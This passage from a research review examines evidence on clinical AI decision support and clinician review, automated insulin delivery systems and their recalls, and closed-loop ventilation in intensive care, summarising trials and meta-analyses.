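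Pooled studies give only a rough idea of how often clinicians working with AI do worse than AI alone. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten eligible studies up to June 2025. In the two that measured diagnosis and treatment together, AI raised clinicians' scores by an average of 4.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 9.1), but the expected effect in a new setting ranged from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. In the studies that included AI alone, clinicians working with AI did not always do better than the AI.

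In a larger analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments from medicine and many other fields. On average, a person and an AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone. Together they tended to do better than the person alone when the person was better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A likely reason is that a person who is worse at the task is also worse at recognising the AI's mistakes.

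If that pattern holds in medicine, review becomes less useful as AI improves. In the trial by Wu and colleagues, doctors did worse than the leading models even with AI help. A meta-analysis by Shan (2025) concluded that language models were less accurate at diagnosis than clinicians, which would favour keeping the doctor, but it appeared before GPT-5.4.

### Evidence from patients in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. Penda's record system includes AI Consult, which sends an officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and returns advice on the case.

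Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI decision support. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients whose officers had AI and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but chance could explain the difference. The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients.

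Officers with AI wrote better notes and more appropriate treatment plans. As with older kinds of decision support, the effect on recorded care was clearer than the effect on patients' health. Most of these patients would have recovered anyway, so even much better treatment might prevent few failures.

The trial had no group treated by AI alone, but it shows how officers handled the advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's "red" alerts, which flagged the most serious problems. It considered the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of cases and unsafe to some degree in 4%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged 716 of the officers' 1,000 responses unjustified. Since so little of the advice was unsafe, in most of those cases officers probably failed to act fully on good advice.

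*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of the same clinics, looked more closely at harmful advice. Trained physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024, when officers had to press a button to get advice. In 115 visits (7.8%) the AI recommended something potentially harmful, most often an unsuitable drug. Officers did not act on this advice in 48 of those visits (42%, 95% confidence interval 33% to 51%), adopted it partly in 42 and adopted it fully in 25. Follow-up found no patient who had come to harm as a result.

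Review therefore completely stopped fewer than half of the harmful recommendations. Before the officers saw any advice, their own notes contained a severe or life-threatening risk in 137 visits (9%), while the AI's advice raised a major safety concern in 37 (2.5%). The two ratings used different scales and the AI had the officer's notes to work from, so these figures do not show that AI alone would be safer. The risks in the officers' notes are still a reason to count clinicians' errors alongside the AI's.

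### How review fails

To measure automation bias, researchers need to know when clinicians accept wrong output, and the surest way is to plant the errors themselves. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and the researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

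When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the X-rays correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy rose with experience, from 19.8% among the least experienced to 24.8% among the moderately experienced and 45.5% among the most experienced. The radiologists may have checked less carefully than they would at work because they knew that no patient would suffer from a mistake. But they also had no queue of patients waiting, which may have given them more time to check.

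Automation bias also makes agreement between doctors and AI hard to interpret. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a study of 102,059 virtual visits in which clinicians chose one of the AI's suggested diagnoses 84.2% of the time. The clinicians could see the suggestions while choosing, so the figure may partly reflect their willingness to defer to the AI. The same problem can affect physician agreement rates in Utah's trials of AI prescribing.

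Clinicians may resist wrong advice better if they form their own opinion first. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. Over 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. When the AI disagreed with them, they accepted its answer 79.2% of the time and were then nearly always right. When they rejected it, they were right only 31.7% of the time.

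Deskilling is slower and harder to measure. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied four Polish centres where, from late 2021, doctors used an AI tool for spotting growths in some examinations but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before and 22.4% of the 648 after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

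This before-and-after study cannot show that the tool caused the drop, because it compared different patients in the two periods and had no comparison centres without AI. The total number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, below the rate before the centres introduced the tool. Such tools usually raise detection, so something other than lost skill, such as workload or a change in patients, may have lowered the rate both with and without AI. Three months is also a short time for experts to lose a skill they had practised for years.

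The finding is a reason to monitor how well doctors perform without AI, but it is too weak to show how fast their skills decline. Full automation would not remove the problem, because the system would still refer its hardest cases to doctors, who would have had less practice on ordinary ones.

### What average scores leave out

Supporters of review argue that it is valuable mainly because doctors prevent rare disasters, which hardly affect an average score. Suppose that over 10,000 visits, AI alone makes 1,000 more good decisions than doctors do, but also makes five potentially fatal errors, four of which a doctor would have caught. The AI would score ten percentage points higher. If the extra good decisions were mostly about matters like ordering a urine culture, patients might still prefer the doctor. Dropping the review would be worthwhile only if preventing one of those four errors did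 less good than 250 of the extra good decisions.

The studies so far are too small to test whether a doctor's review improves on AI working alone. If a type of error never occurred in 461 visits, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 150. In the Kenyan trial, 33 of the 9,691 patients died or went into hospital, and Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in how often these events occur would take more than 100,000 patients.

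The little evidence on serious AI errors does not suggest that doctors reliably catch them. At Cedars-Sinai, the AI's advice was potentially harmful in about 13 visits, and in about eight of those the raters judged the doctor's decision potentially harmful too. Thirteen visits are too few for a firm conclusion, and some of the doctors may never have seen the advice. Still, a hospital that relies on doctors' review to prevent serious harm should test whether the review works.

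The other main objection is that written cases leave out the gathering of information, because somebody has already interviewed the patient, examined them and picked out the facts that matter. Goh and colleagues gave this as a reason not to use their results to justify diagnosis by AI without a doctor. Their cases came from clinicians' summaries, so the AI's score of 92% partly depended on human work.

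A trial with members of the public shows how large this effect can be. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems. Language models that received the full descriptions named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who described the same problems to the models in their own words identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people using their usual sources. Users often left out important details, and the models did not always ask for them.

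The software at Cedars-Sinai did collect its own information, through a structured set of questions, and still scored well. The objection is therefore weaker for common complaints that patients can describe in an app, but it remains strong where the diagnosis depends on an examination. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer in Nairobi named Njeri, who heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She credits AI Consult with helping her catch a heart defect she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed the defect. The AI may have prompted her to examine the child more carefully, but it could not have listened to the heart itself.

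A doctor who reviews the AI's recommendation and also sees the patient may learn something that changes the correct answer. Only reading and signing the recommendation adds no information about the patient. Evidence that this sign-off adds little therefore does not justify ending review by doctors who also see the patient.

### How often review stops a wrong recommendation

In the break-even model, *r* is the share of wrong recommendations that clinicians reject. The earlier examples used 0.8. Four of the studies above allow a rough estimate of *r*, although their definitions of a wrong recommendation differ.

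| Study | What counts as stopping wrong advice | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Mammography experiment | Radiologist gives the correct rating despite a wrong suggestion | 0.20 to 0.46, depending on experience |
| Kenyan safety review | Officer does not act on potentially harmful advice | 0.42 |
| Cedars-Sinai | Doctor's decision is at least reasonable when the AI's is not | About 0.6 |
| Ear images | Clinician rejects a wrong answer that differs from their own | At least 0.67 |

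All of these estimates could fall below 0.8. The ear study's figure is the highest partly because the study counts only cases where the clinician already disagreed with the AI. The Cedars-Sinai figure includes doctors who reached a good decision without reading the AI's advice, so it measures the protection from having a doctor see the patient rather than from the doctor's review of the advice alone.

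In the earlier example of a system that is right 95% of the time, using the Kenyan figure of 0.42 raises the value of *H*/*B* below which automation does better. It rises from 11.9 to about 22.6 if clinicians follow half of the correct advice, and from 2.4 to 4.5 if they follow 90% of it.

The ratings from Cedars-Sinai allow a more direct calculation. In about 70 of the 461 visits, the AI's advice was at least reasonable and the doctor's decision was not. The reverse was true in about 38. Using the AI's advice in every visit would therefore have gained 70 acceptable decisions and lost 38, which gives a limit of about 1.8, a narrow margin for a sample chosen to suit the software. The AI's lead would disappear if the raters, who knew which decisions were the doctor's, had been too harsh on the doctor in 32 of the 70 visits.

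A hospital could measure its own *r* before deciding whether to keep the review. It could plant known errors among the recommendations its doctors check, with a safeguard to stop any they approve from reaching a patient. Fifty planted errors would usually be enough to tell an *r* of 0.4 from one of 0.8. The hospital would also need to count how often the same doctors reject correct advice, and repeat the test as the software and the doctors' skills change.

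## Automated insulin delivery

An automated insulin system gives doses that no doctor or nurse has approved. It measures a patient's glucose (blood sugar) every few minutes, day and night, and adjusts the insulin dose each time. It is probably the most widely used closed-loop system in which patients knowingly bear the risk.

Most users have type 1 diabetes, a disease in which the body no longer makes insulin, the hormone that lowers glucose. Without a closed loop, they work out their own doses several times a day and take them by injection or pump. Automation therefore replaces the patient's judgement more than the doctor's.

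Too little insulin lets glucose rise, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over many years. A severe shortage leads to diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that can kill within days. Too much insulin makes glucose fall too low (hypoglycaemia), which can cause confusion, seizures or death.

### One cycle of the loop

A system consists of a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and an algorithm that adjusts the dose every five minutes, according to Medical Xpress' *'Open source' automated insulin delivery systems help people with type 1 diabetes* (2022). The algorithm runs on the pump or on a phone. A typical cycle has five steps:

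1. The sensor, which has a thin probe under the skin, measures glucose and sends the reading to the algorithm.
2. The algorithm predicts where glucose is heading. It uses recent readings, the insulin from earlier doses that is still active, and any food the user has entered.
3. It compares the prediction with a target and calculates how much insulin would close the gap.
4. It checks the dose against safety limits, such as a maximum dose, and cuts or stops insulin if it predicts hypoglycaemia.
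5. The pump delivers the dose through a short tube under the skin.

Suppose the sensor reads 200 mg/dL, the target is 110, and one unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by 50. Insulin from an earlier dose will lower it by another 40, so the algorithm predicts 160. One unit would close the remaining gap of 50. An algorithm that ignored the earlier dose would give 1.8 units, and the patient would end up at about 70, close to hypoglycaemia. A cautious system might give only part of the unit now, because it will have a new reading in five minutes.

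Repeated measurement corrects many dosing errors. If a unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL instead of 50, the readings stay high and the algorithm gives more. Repeated measurement can't correct for a sensor that reads too low, because each new dose depends on the same faulty readings. The algorithm also can't remove insulin that the pump has already delivered, which keeps working for hours.

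### Why meals are the hard part

Glucose from food often enters the blood faster than injected insulin can act. In a hybrid closed loop, the user announces each meal, usually by entering the grams of carbohydrate, and the pump gives a dose before the meal. Between meals, the system adjusts insulin automatically. People often misjudge the carbohydrate or forget to enter it, and their glucose then rises too far.

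A loop without meal announcements has to recognise a meal from the rise in glucose. Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues (2026) reviewed 69 studies of algorithms that do this in *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*. The median algorithm detected 88% of meals, and 93% of its detections were real meals. Detection typically took 25 to 40 minutes. For someone who eats three meals a day, a system with those figures would miss two or three meals a week and mistake something else for a meal once or twice. After a missed meal the loop can still respond to high glucose, but after a false detection it may give insulin the patient doesn't need. Many of the studies used simulated patients, so performance in daily life is less certain.

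Researchers disagree about what "fully closed loop" means. Some use it for any system without meal announcements, and others only for one that needs no input at all. *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) describes the progression by the work left to the user, and the table uses the same steps.

| System | What it does | What the user still does |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive suspension | Stops insulin when it predicts hypoglycaemia | Treats high glucose, doses for meals, allows for exercise |
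| Hybrid closed loop | Also gives more insulin when glucose is high | Announces meals and exercise |
| Loop without meal announcements | Also doses for meals once glucose starts to rise | Allows for exercise and illness |
| Loop without any announcements | Also copes with exercise, stress and illness | Deals with equipment failures |

The user has to deal with equipment failures at every level. In January 2026, Lal and colleagues reported that no commercial system had regulatory clearance for use without meal announcements.

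### Trials from advice to full automation

The usual measure in these trials is time in range, the percentage of time that a continuous glucose sensor reads between 70 and 180 mg/dL (3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L). One percentage point is about 14 minutes a day. Some trials use a narrower range, which gives a lower percentage for the same patient.

Systems that only advise on insulin doses have a mixed record. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a 2026 review, describes a crossover trial of a dose calculator that adapted its advice to each user. Among the 33 adults in the analysis, who had type 1 diabetes and injected their own insulin, daytime time in range improved no more with the adaptive calculator than with an ordinary one. They accepted 78.7% of the adaptive calculator's mealtime doses and 93.5% of the ordinary calculator's.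 As with overridden drug alerts, these rates don't show whether users were right to reject the other doses.

*Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) tested a system that chose the insulin dose but left the injection to the patient. The eight-week trial randomised 32 adults with type 2 diabetes, in which the body responds poorly to insulin. Sixteen received a smart speaker that asked each day about their morning glucose and recent insulin, then told them what dose to take. The other 16 had usual care. A clinician approved the starting dose, the target and the rules for each patient using the speaker, but did not approve each dose change. The "AI" handled the conversation, while fixed rules from clinical guidelines set the dose.

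Patients with the speaker reached their target glucose after a median of 15 days. Fewer than half of the usual-care group reached it by the end of the 56-day trial. By then, 81% of the speaker group and 25% of the usual-care group had their glucose under control.

The speaker changed each patient's dose an average of 7.3 times, compared with 1.6 times in usual care, where patients saw a diabetes clinician only about once in eight weeks. The benefit probably came from frequent adjustment rather than better judgement about each dose. A nurse who phoned every day and followed the same rules might have done as well, but at much greater cost. The trial was very small, and the researchers excluded people who could not manage the technology at home, so it can't show how safe the approach would be for most patients.

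Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) provided the standard evidence for hybrid loops in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*. They assigned 112 patients aged 14 or older to a hybrid loop called Control-IQ and 56 to a pump and sensor that did not communicate. Time in range rose from 61% to 71% with the loop and stayed at 59% without it. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9 to 14), or 2.6 hours a day.

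The gain was largest just before dawn. At 5 a.m., the median time in range was 89% with the loop and 62% without it. Most patients were asleep then and could not have acted on a recommendation on a screen. This is close to the case in the break-even model where automation has its greatest advantage because nobody is there to act on advice.

Two features of the trial could have exaggerated the benefit. The control group's pumps could not suspend insulin in response to predicted hypoglycaemia, as some newer pumps can. Patients with the loop also had more unscheduled visits (68 compared with 13), although Brown and colleagues attribute these to the use of an experimental device. Neither seems likely to account for an 11-point difference that appeared in the first month and lasted all six months.

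Hospitals have tested loops that need no meal announcements. In *Fully closed-loop insulin delivery in inpatients receiving nutritional support*, Boughton, Bally and colleagues (2019) studied 43 patients in the UK and Switzerland who were fed through a tube into the gut or a vein. Such feeding often raises glucose, and staff find it hard to adjust insulin when a feed stops unexpectedly. *Closed-loop management of inpatient hyperglycemia* reports that their glucose was between 100 and 180 mg/dL for 68% of the time with the loop and 36% with standard treatment. Hypoglycaemia did not increase. This was a favourable setting for automation because hospital staff were nearby if the equipment failed.

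A similar loop also worked outside hospital for patients on dialysis. *Fully automated closed-loop glucose control compared with standard insulin therapy in adults* reports a crossover trial in which 26 people with type 2 diabetes, average age 68, used the loop and standard treatment for 20 days each. Their glucose was in the target range 52.8% of the time with the loop and 37.7% with standard treatment. The range was nearly the same narrow one used in the hospital trial.

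The most direct test of removing meal announcements is CLOSE-IT, whose preliminary results appeared at a conference in 2025. In the design described by Lal and colleagues, adults with type 1 diabetes first used a loop with meal announcements for 12 weeks, and were then randomly assigned to continue announcing meals or to stop for another 12 weeks. At the end of the trial, time in range was 69% for those who continued and 66% for those who stopped. After adjustment, it was 2.2 percentage points lower for those who stopped, or about half an hour a day (95% confidence interval from 6.2 points worse to 1.7 better). That met the trial's criterion for non-inferiority, so any loss was probably smaller than a limit set in advance. The trial excluded people on low-carbohydrate diets, whose meals would have been easier for the algorithm to handle.

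CLOSE-IT shows that the final step of automation, removing the need to announce meals, may add little to glucose control. In the trial by Brown and colleagues, moving from manual dosing to a hybrid loop increased time in the target range by 11 percentage points. In CLOSE-IT, going from announced to unannounced meals brought no measurable gain and may have slightly reduced time in range. This last step is meant to save the user work, and it is for the user to judge whether that is worth a possible extra half hour a day outside the target range.

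The result could be different for people who rarely announce their meals. Their realistic alternative is a hybrid loop that often lacks the meal information it needs, so a fully closed loop, which doesn't need it, might improve their glucose. *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* (2025) concerns a trial in such a group, 24 adolescents who all had average glucose above the recommended level despite using pumps. Each used a fully closed loop for eight weeks and their usual pump with a sensor for another eight. The loop had optional "Boost" and "Ease Off" buttons to make dosing stronger or weaker, but the researchers told participants not to use them routinely. *The CRUMB study* (Lo Presti, Scirè Calabrisotto and colleagues, 2026) reports a small crossover trial of how loops handle adolescents' unannounced breakfasts.

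In type 2 diabetes, the evidence for closed loops in general is growing. Ali, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, pooled ten randomised trials with 786 adults and found that time in range increased by 22 percentage points, or more than five hours a day. *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of fully closed-loop insulin delivery* describes a larger and longer planned trial, a 26-week comparison in 244 people.

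### Glucose measures and outcomes patients feel

Time in range and glycated haemoglobin are both measures of glucose, and patients do not feel either directly. Glycated haemoglobin, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months, was 0.33 percentage points lower with the loop in the trial by Brown and colleagues. Lower glucose protects the eyes and kidneys over many years, so these results are good evidence of a likely benefit, but no trial here lasted long enough to observe it.

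Patients do feel severe hypoglycaemia, in which they need another person's help. None occurred in either group of the trial by Brown and colleagues, which is reassuring but is weak evidence of how the treatments compare. Seven of the 168 participants had a severe episode in the year before the trial, so at the same rate only three or four would have had one in six months. With no events in about 56 patient-years of loop use, the true rate could still be as high as 5 per 100 patients a year. The loop did reduce time below 70 mg/dL by 13 minutes a day, which suggests fewer severe episodes in the long run.

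Very high glucose can also make people thirsty and tired. Glucose stayed above 300 mg/dL for at least 15 minutes a median of 1.2 times a week with the loop and 2.7 times without it.

Nayak and colleagues measured patients' distress about their diabetes on a scale from 0 to 20. Scores fell by 1.9 points with the speaker and rose by 1.7 with usual care. The speaker group began with more distress (8.4 compared with 6.5), so part of the difference could be a return towards the average. Patients also knew which treatment they had. Each group had about ten episodes of mild hypoglycaemia and no severe ones.

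Removing meal announcements should make daily life easier, but it may also make users less attentive. Lal and colleagues note that users who no longer interact with the system at every meal find it harder to remember to tell it about exercise. Forgetting matters because exercise makes the body more sensitive to insulin, so a dose already under the skin can cause hypoglycaemia. Lal and colleagues also suggest that people may exercise less because exercise still requires extra steps.

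### Device failures and recalls

The largest recent count of injuries comes from a sensor fault. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* concerns certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors that gave readings below the true glucose level. A user who believed the readings might eat sugar they did not need or skip insulin they needed. By 7 January 2026 the manufacturer, Abbott, had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault. HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott glucose sensors recalled after faulty readings linked to deaths* (2025) reported that about 3 million sensors were involved and that none of the deaths reported by then had occurred in the United States.

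People can use these sensors alone or with a connected insulin device, and the FDA's totals do not separate the two groups, so the deaths are not evidence that closed loops killed anyone. But the same fault could be worse in a loop, which would cut insulin without the user's approval. Someone who dosed by hand could notice that the reading did not match how they felt and check it with a finger-prick test.

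Pump faults can also cause errors in automated dosing. FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* describes Omnipod 5 pumps in which insulin could leak before it reached the body. As glucose rises, the algorithm increases the dose, but some of the extra insulin may leak too. The pump does not detect the leak, though an alert may eventually appear because the algorithm has reached its dosing limits, according to an FDA recall record. Users could also receive too little insulin without any alarm. By 17 April 2026 the manufacturer, Insulet, had reported 476 serious injuries and no deaths.

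In May 2026, a further recall for torn tubing covered the Omnipod DASH and Eros as well as the Omnipod 5, according to epocrates' *Omnipod Pod recall* (2026). The DASH and Eros do not adjust doses automatically, so the leak was not specific to automated pumps. According to an FDA record, another recall covered Medtronic MiniMed pumps, which could deliver too much insulin when held above where the tube enters the body and too little when held below it.

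Software faults are more specific to closed loops. According to the FDA, one recall of Tandem pumps with the Control-IQ+ algorithm and a particular sensor involved a defect that could trigger an unexpected automatic dose and cause hypoglycaemia. A Tandem phone app that displays the pump's data also interrupted treatment. The app kept crashing and restarting, and the constant radio contact drained the pump's battery until the pump sounded an alarm and then shut down, according to TechYes' *Fda recall tandem diabetes care insulin pump mobile app*.

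In March 2019, researchers in the trial by Brown and colleagues discovered a software error that could stop insulin for up to several hours or cause a wrong dose when delivery restarted. They switched off the automatic mode for 33 patients, who set their own doses for a median of 14 days until an update arrived. Nobody suffered serious harm. Every patient's software had the same error, but the researchers could correct it for everyone at once.

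Failures of the tube that carries insulin into the body were the main source of adverse events in that trial. The 112 patients with the loop had 17 adverse events, including one case of ketoacidosis, while the 56 controls had two adverse events. Brown and colleagues suspect that stricter reporting rules for the experimental pump explain the difference. Days with a high reading for ketones, the acids that build up in ketoacidosis, were no more common with the loop, which gives their explanation some support. Lal and colleagues nevertheless mention a continuing concern that ketoacidosis may be more common with automated systems than with pumps that users control.

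The recall figures can't settle that question because they count faulty sensors without showing how many people wore one or for how long. The reports also don't prove that the fault caused each injury, and publicity changes how many reports are made. According to Fierce Biotech's *Insulet recalls certain Omnipod 5 pumps over insulin leak risks*, Insulet knew of 18 serious cases when its Omnipod 5 recall began in March 2026. About five weeks later, it knew of 476. Most of that increase probably came from people reporting earlier injuries, though some injuries may have been new.

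The figures also leave out the harm that automation prevents. No device is recalled when a patient misreads a syringe and takes double the dose, and nobody files a report when a loop stops insulin in time to prevent a seizure. A fair comparison would require counting severe hypoglycaemia, ketoacidosis and deaths per patient-year in similar people with and without a loop.

### Systems that patients built themselves

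Some patients accepted these risks before any regulator had assessed them. Dana Lewis, an American with type 1 diabetes, and her partner developed an algorithm that linked older pump and sensor models. In 2015 they published the code so that anyone could build the system, according to The Hospitalist (2022), a news site for hospital doctors. The first users assembled their systems from consumer electronics, and later versions ran on phones. The users called their movement #WeAreNotWaiting because companies did not yet sell a closed loop.

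People who used open-source insulin delivery systems wanted to reduce both dangerous glucose levels and the constant work of preventing them. But they became responsible for the settings, and a wrong number could cause an overdose. They had no company help line and relied on other users for advice. Sensors and tubes could fail, as they do in commercial systems. Users had some protection because anyone could inspect the code and see a public list of known faults, whereas many companies keep their algorithms secret.

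Early users had little evidence to guide them. *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* notes that a review of the field found only six observational studies, two case reports and one anecdotal study. Users in these studies reported better glucose control and less fear of hypoglycaemia, but people who had been harmed or had stopped using the systems were less likely to be included.

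In 2019, according to The Hospitalist, the FDA warned against using unapproved devices or algorithms, and some doctors were reluctant to support patients who used them. *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reports the CREATE trial in New Zealand, the first large test of these concerns. The trial randomised 48 children and 49 adults to an open-source loop or to a pump and sensor without automation. A public research agency paid for it.

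After 24 weeks, time in range had risen from 61.2% to 71.2% with the loop and fallen from 57.7% to 54.5% without it. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 18.8), or 3 hours and 21 minutes a day. Children and adults gained about equally. Two patients left the loop group because of connection problems, and nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis.

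The trial is strong evidence that the algorithm improves glucose control, but weaker evidence about the safety of building a loop at home. The researchers supplied a modified version of the software with a matching pump and sensor, so participants avoided much of the risk of choosing compatible parts and assembling a system. The 44 loop users also contributed only about 20 patient-years, and seeing no severe events in that time is compatible with a true rate of up to 15 per 100 patients a year.

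Other studies have had similar results. Wilkinson and de Bock (2023), in *Analysis of “Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System”*, discuss a four-week crossover trial in 20 adults that found glucose results similar to those of commercial loops and no safety concerns. Hejla, Hawke and colleagues (2026), in *Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes*, compared the records of young people in British Columbia who used open-source and commercial systems, and also found similar glucose control. Families had chosen which system to use, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

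The FDA later cleared Tidepool Loop, an algorithm that came from the patient community, whereas the home-built versions had not passed a regulator's review. An international group of clinicians and researchers also published guidance supporting open-source systems, and asked clinicians to discuss them openly with patients and make decisions jointly.

Lal and colleagues report that open-source systems are now the only ones people can use in daily life without announcing meals. Several of them have helped develop or study such systems, so they are not neutral, but their claim is a factual one about which products regulators have cleared. Patients are once again using a form of automation at their own risk while companies test their own systems.

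### How far these users speak for others

People who build or seek out a closed loop differ from typical patients. In *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop*, Lum, Bailey and colleagues (2021) followed 558 people who started an open-source system on their own or with community instructions. At the start, their average glycated haemoglobin was 6.8%, compared with 7.4% in the trial by Brown and colleagues. Their glucose was in range 67% of the time before they used the loop and 73% with it. They had less room for improvement than most patients, but were probably also better at noticing when something was wrong.

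Participants in the hybrid loop trial were also unusual in their education and income. About 83% had at least a bachelor's degree, counting the parents' education for younger participants, and only 12 reported a household income below $50,000 a year. The benefit appeared similar across income and education levels, but 12 people are too few to show that it holds for poorer patients.

There is better evidence that the glucose benefit extends to people without technical skills. Most participants in CREATE had never used automated delivery, and their gain was at least as large as that in the trial by Brown and colleagues. Lal and colleagues cite international surveys in which many people without a technical background had built and used a system successfully, although those who tried and failed would be harder to find.

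New users may be less able than experienced ones to deal with a failure. Suppose a pump's tube leaks overnight. An experienced user wakes to a reading of 300 mg/dL, sees that the last three doses had no effect, changes the tube and injects insulin with a pen. A new user may see that the pump is still giving doses and assume that it is correcting the problem. This automation bias could turn a few hours of high glucose into ketoacidosis. A trial in which staff train participants and phone them regularly will underestimate how often that happens. Before offering loops more widely, a clinic could test whether its patients recognise a simulated leak and know what to do.

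Attitudes to risk are also hard to generalise. People who built their own loops knew how dangerous and tiring manual dosing was for them, and decided that an untested device was better. Patients who refused or stopped using the device may have judged the risk differently. Studies of users cannot include these patients, but choice experiments can.

Some users never made the choice themselves. Lum and colleagues followed participants as young as one, whose parents had accepted the risk for them. Parents may be more cautious with a child than with themselves, or more willing to try a loop because they fear that the child's glucose will fall too low at night. Some hospital patients are too ill to watch the readings or respond to an alarm. They depend on staff to notice a failure, whereas a healthy adult who accepts a loop at home expects to be able to switch it off.

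## Automated ventilation and sedation

Most patients on a ventilator in intensive care cannot watch the machine or switch it off, and patients sedated for a bowel examination can do very little. Their safety depends on the limits in the software and on the staff nearby.

### What a closed-loop ventilator controls

A ventilator pushes air through a tube in the windpipe into the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe well enough alone. Breaths that are too large can injure the lungs, and long periods of full support can weaken the breathing muscles, so staff have to keep adjusting the settings. They often lack the time and adjust them once an hour at best, according to Botta, Tsonas and colleagues (2022) in *Effect of Automated Closed-loop ventilation versus convenTional VEntilation on duration and quality*, the protocol for a large trial called ACTiVE.

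A closed-loop ventilator can adjust its settings from one breath to the next. ACTiVE tested INTELLiVENT-ASV, a mode on ventilators from the Swiss company Hamilton Medical.

| What the ventilator measures | What it changes | What staff set |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide in exhaled air | Size and number of breaths | Target range, and the patient's sex and height |
| Oxygen in the blood | Oxygen in the supplied air, and the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths | Target range, and sometimes the pressure itself |
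| The patient's own breaths | Amount of support, which it restores if the patient gets worse | Whether the ventilator may run its own test of breathing with minimal support |

The usual target for carbon dioxide is 35 to 45 mmHg, according to *ACTiVE*, an appraisal on The Bottom Line, a website for intensive care doctors. If the level rises to 50, the ventilator moves more air each minute, using the combination of breath size and rate that a formula predicts will take the least effort. For a patient with a brain injury, staff select a preset that keeps carbon dioxide near 35 and oxygen higher than usual. Staff can change the settings at any time, and only they decide when to remove the tube.

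Automated ventilation, like automated insulin delivery, is limited by the accuracy of its sensors. ACTiVE excluded patients with carbon monoxide poisoning, for example, because the poisoning makes the usual skin sensor for blood oxygen unreliable.

### The ACTiVE trial

*Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) reports results from seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland. The units enrolled adults within an hour of starting ventilation if doctors expected them to need it for at least a day. The analysis included 602 patients on closed-loop ventilation and 599 on conventional ventilation.

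In the conventional group, staff followed limits on breath size and pressure, and checked at least three times a day whether the patient could manage with less support. Both groups had the same rules for sedation and for removing the tube.

The main outcome was ventilator-free days, the number of days in the first 28 that a patient was alive and off the ventilator. Patients who died within that time scored zero. The median was 16.7 days with the loop and 16.3 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain (odds ratio 0.91, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.06). By day 28, 37.2% of patients with the loop and 36.5% of those without it had died.

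Among survivors, ventilation lasted 3.3 days with automation and 2.6 days without it. The confidence interval for the difference ran from about zero to 1.4 days longer with automation, so the trial found no evidence that automation got survivors off the ventilator sooner. Staff used the assigned type of ventilation almost all the time, so low use of automation cannot explain the result.

The loop did control breathing better. Researchers used breath size, pressure, oxygen and carbon dioxide to class ventilation as optimal, acceptable or critical. The share of ventilation in the critical zone was 26.9% with the loop and 45.0% without it. But these data came from only 13% of patients, in hospitals with suitable recording equipment. The Bottom Line also notes that the zones are partly subjective.

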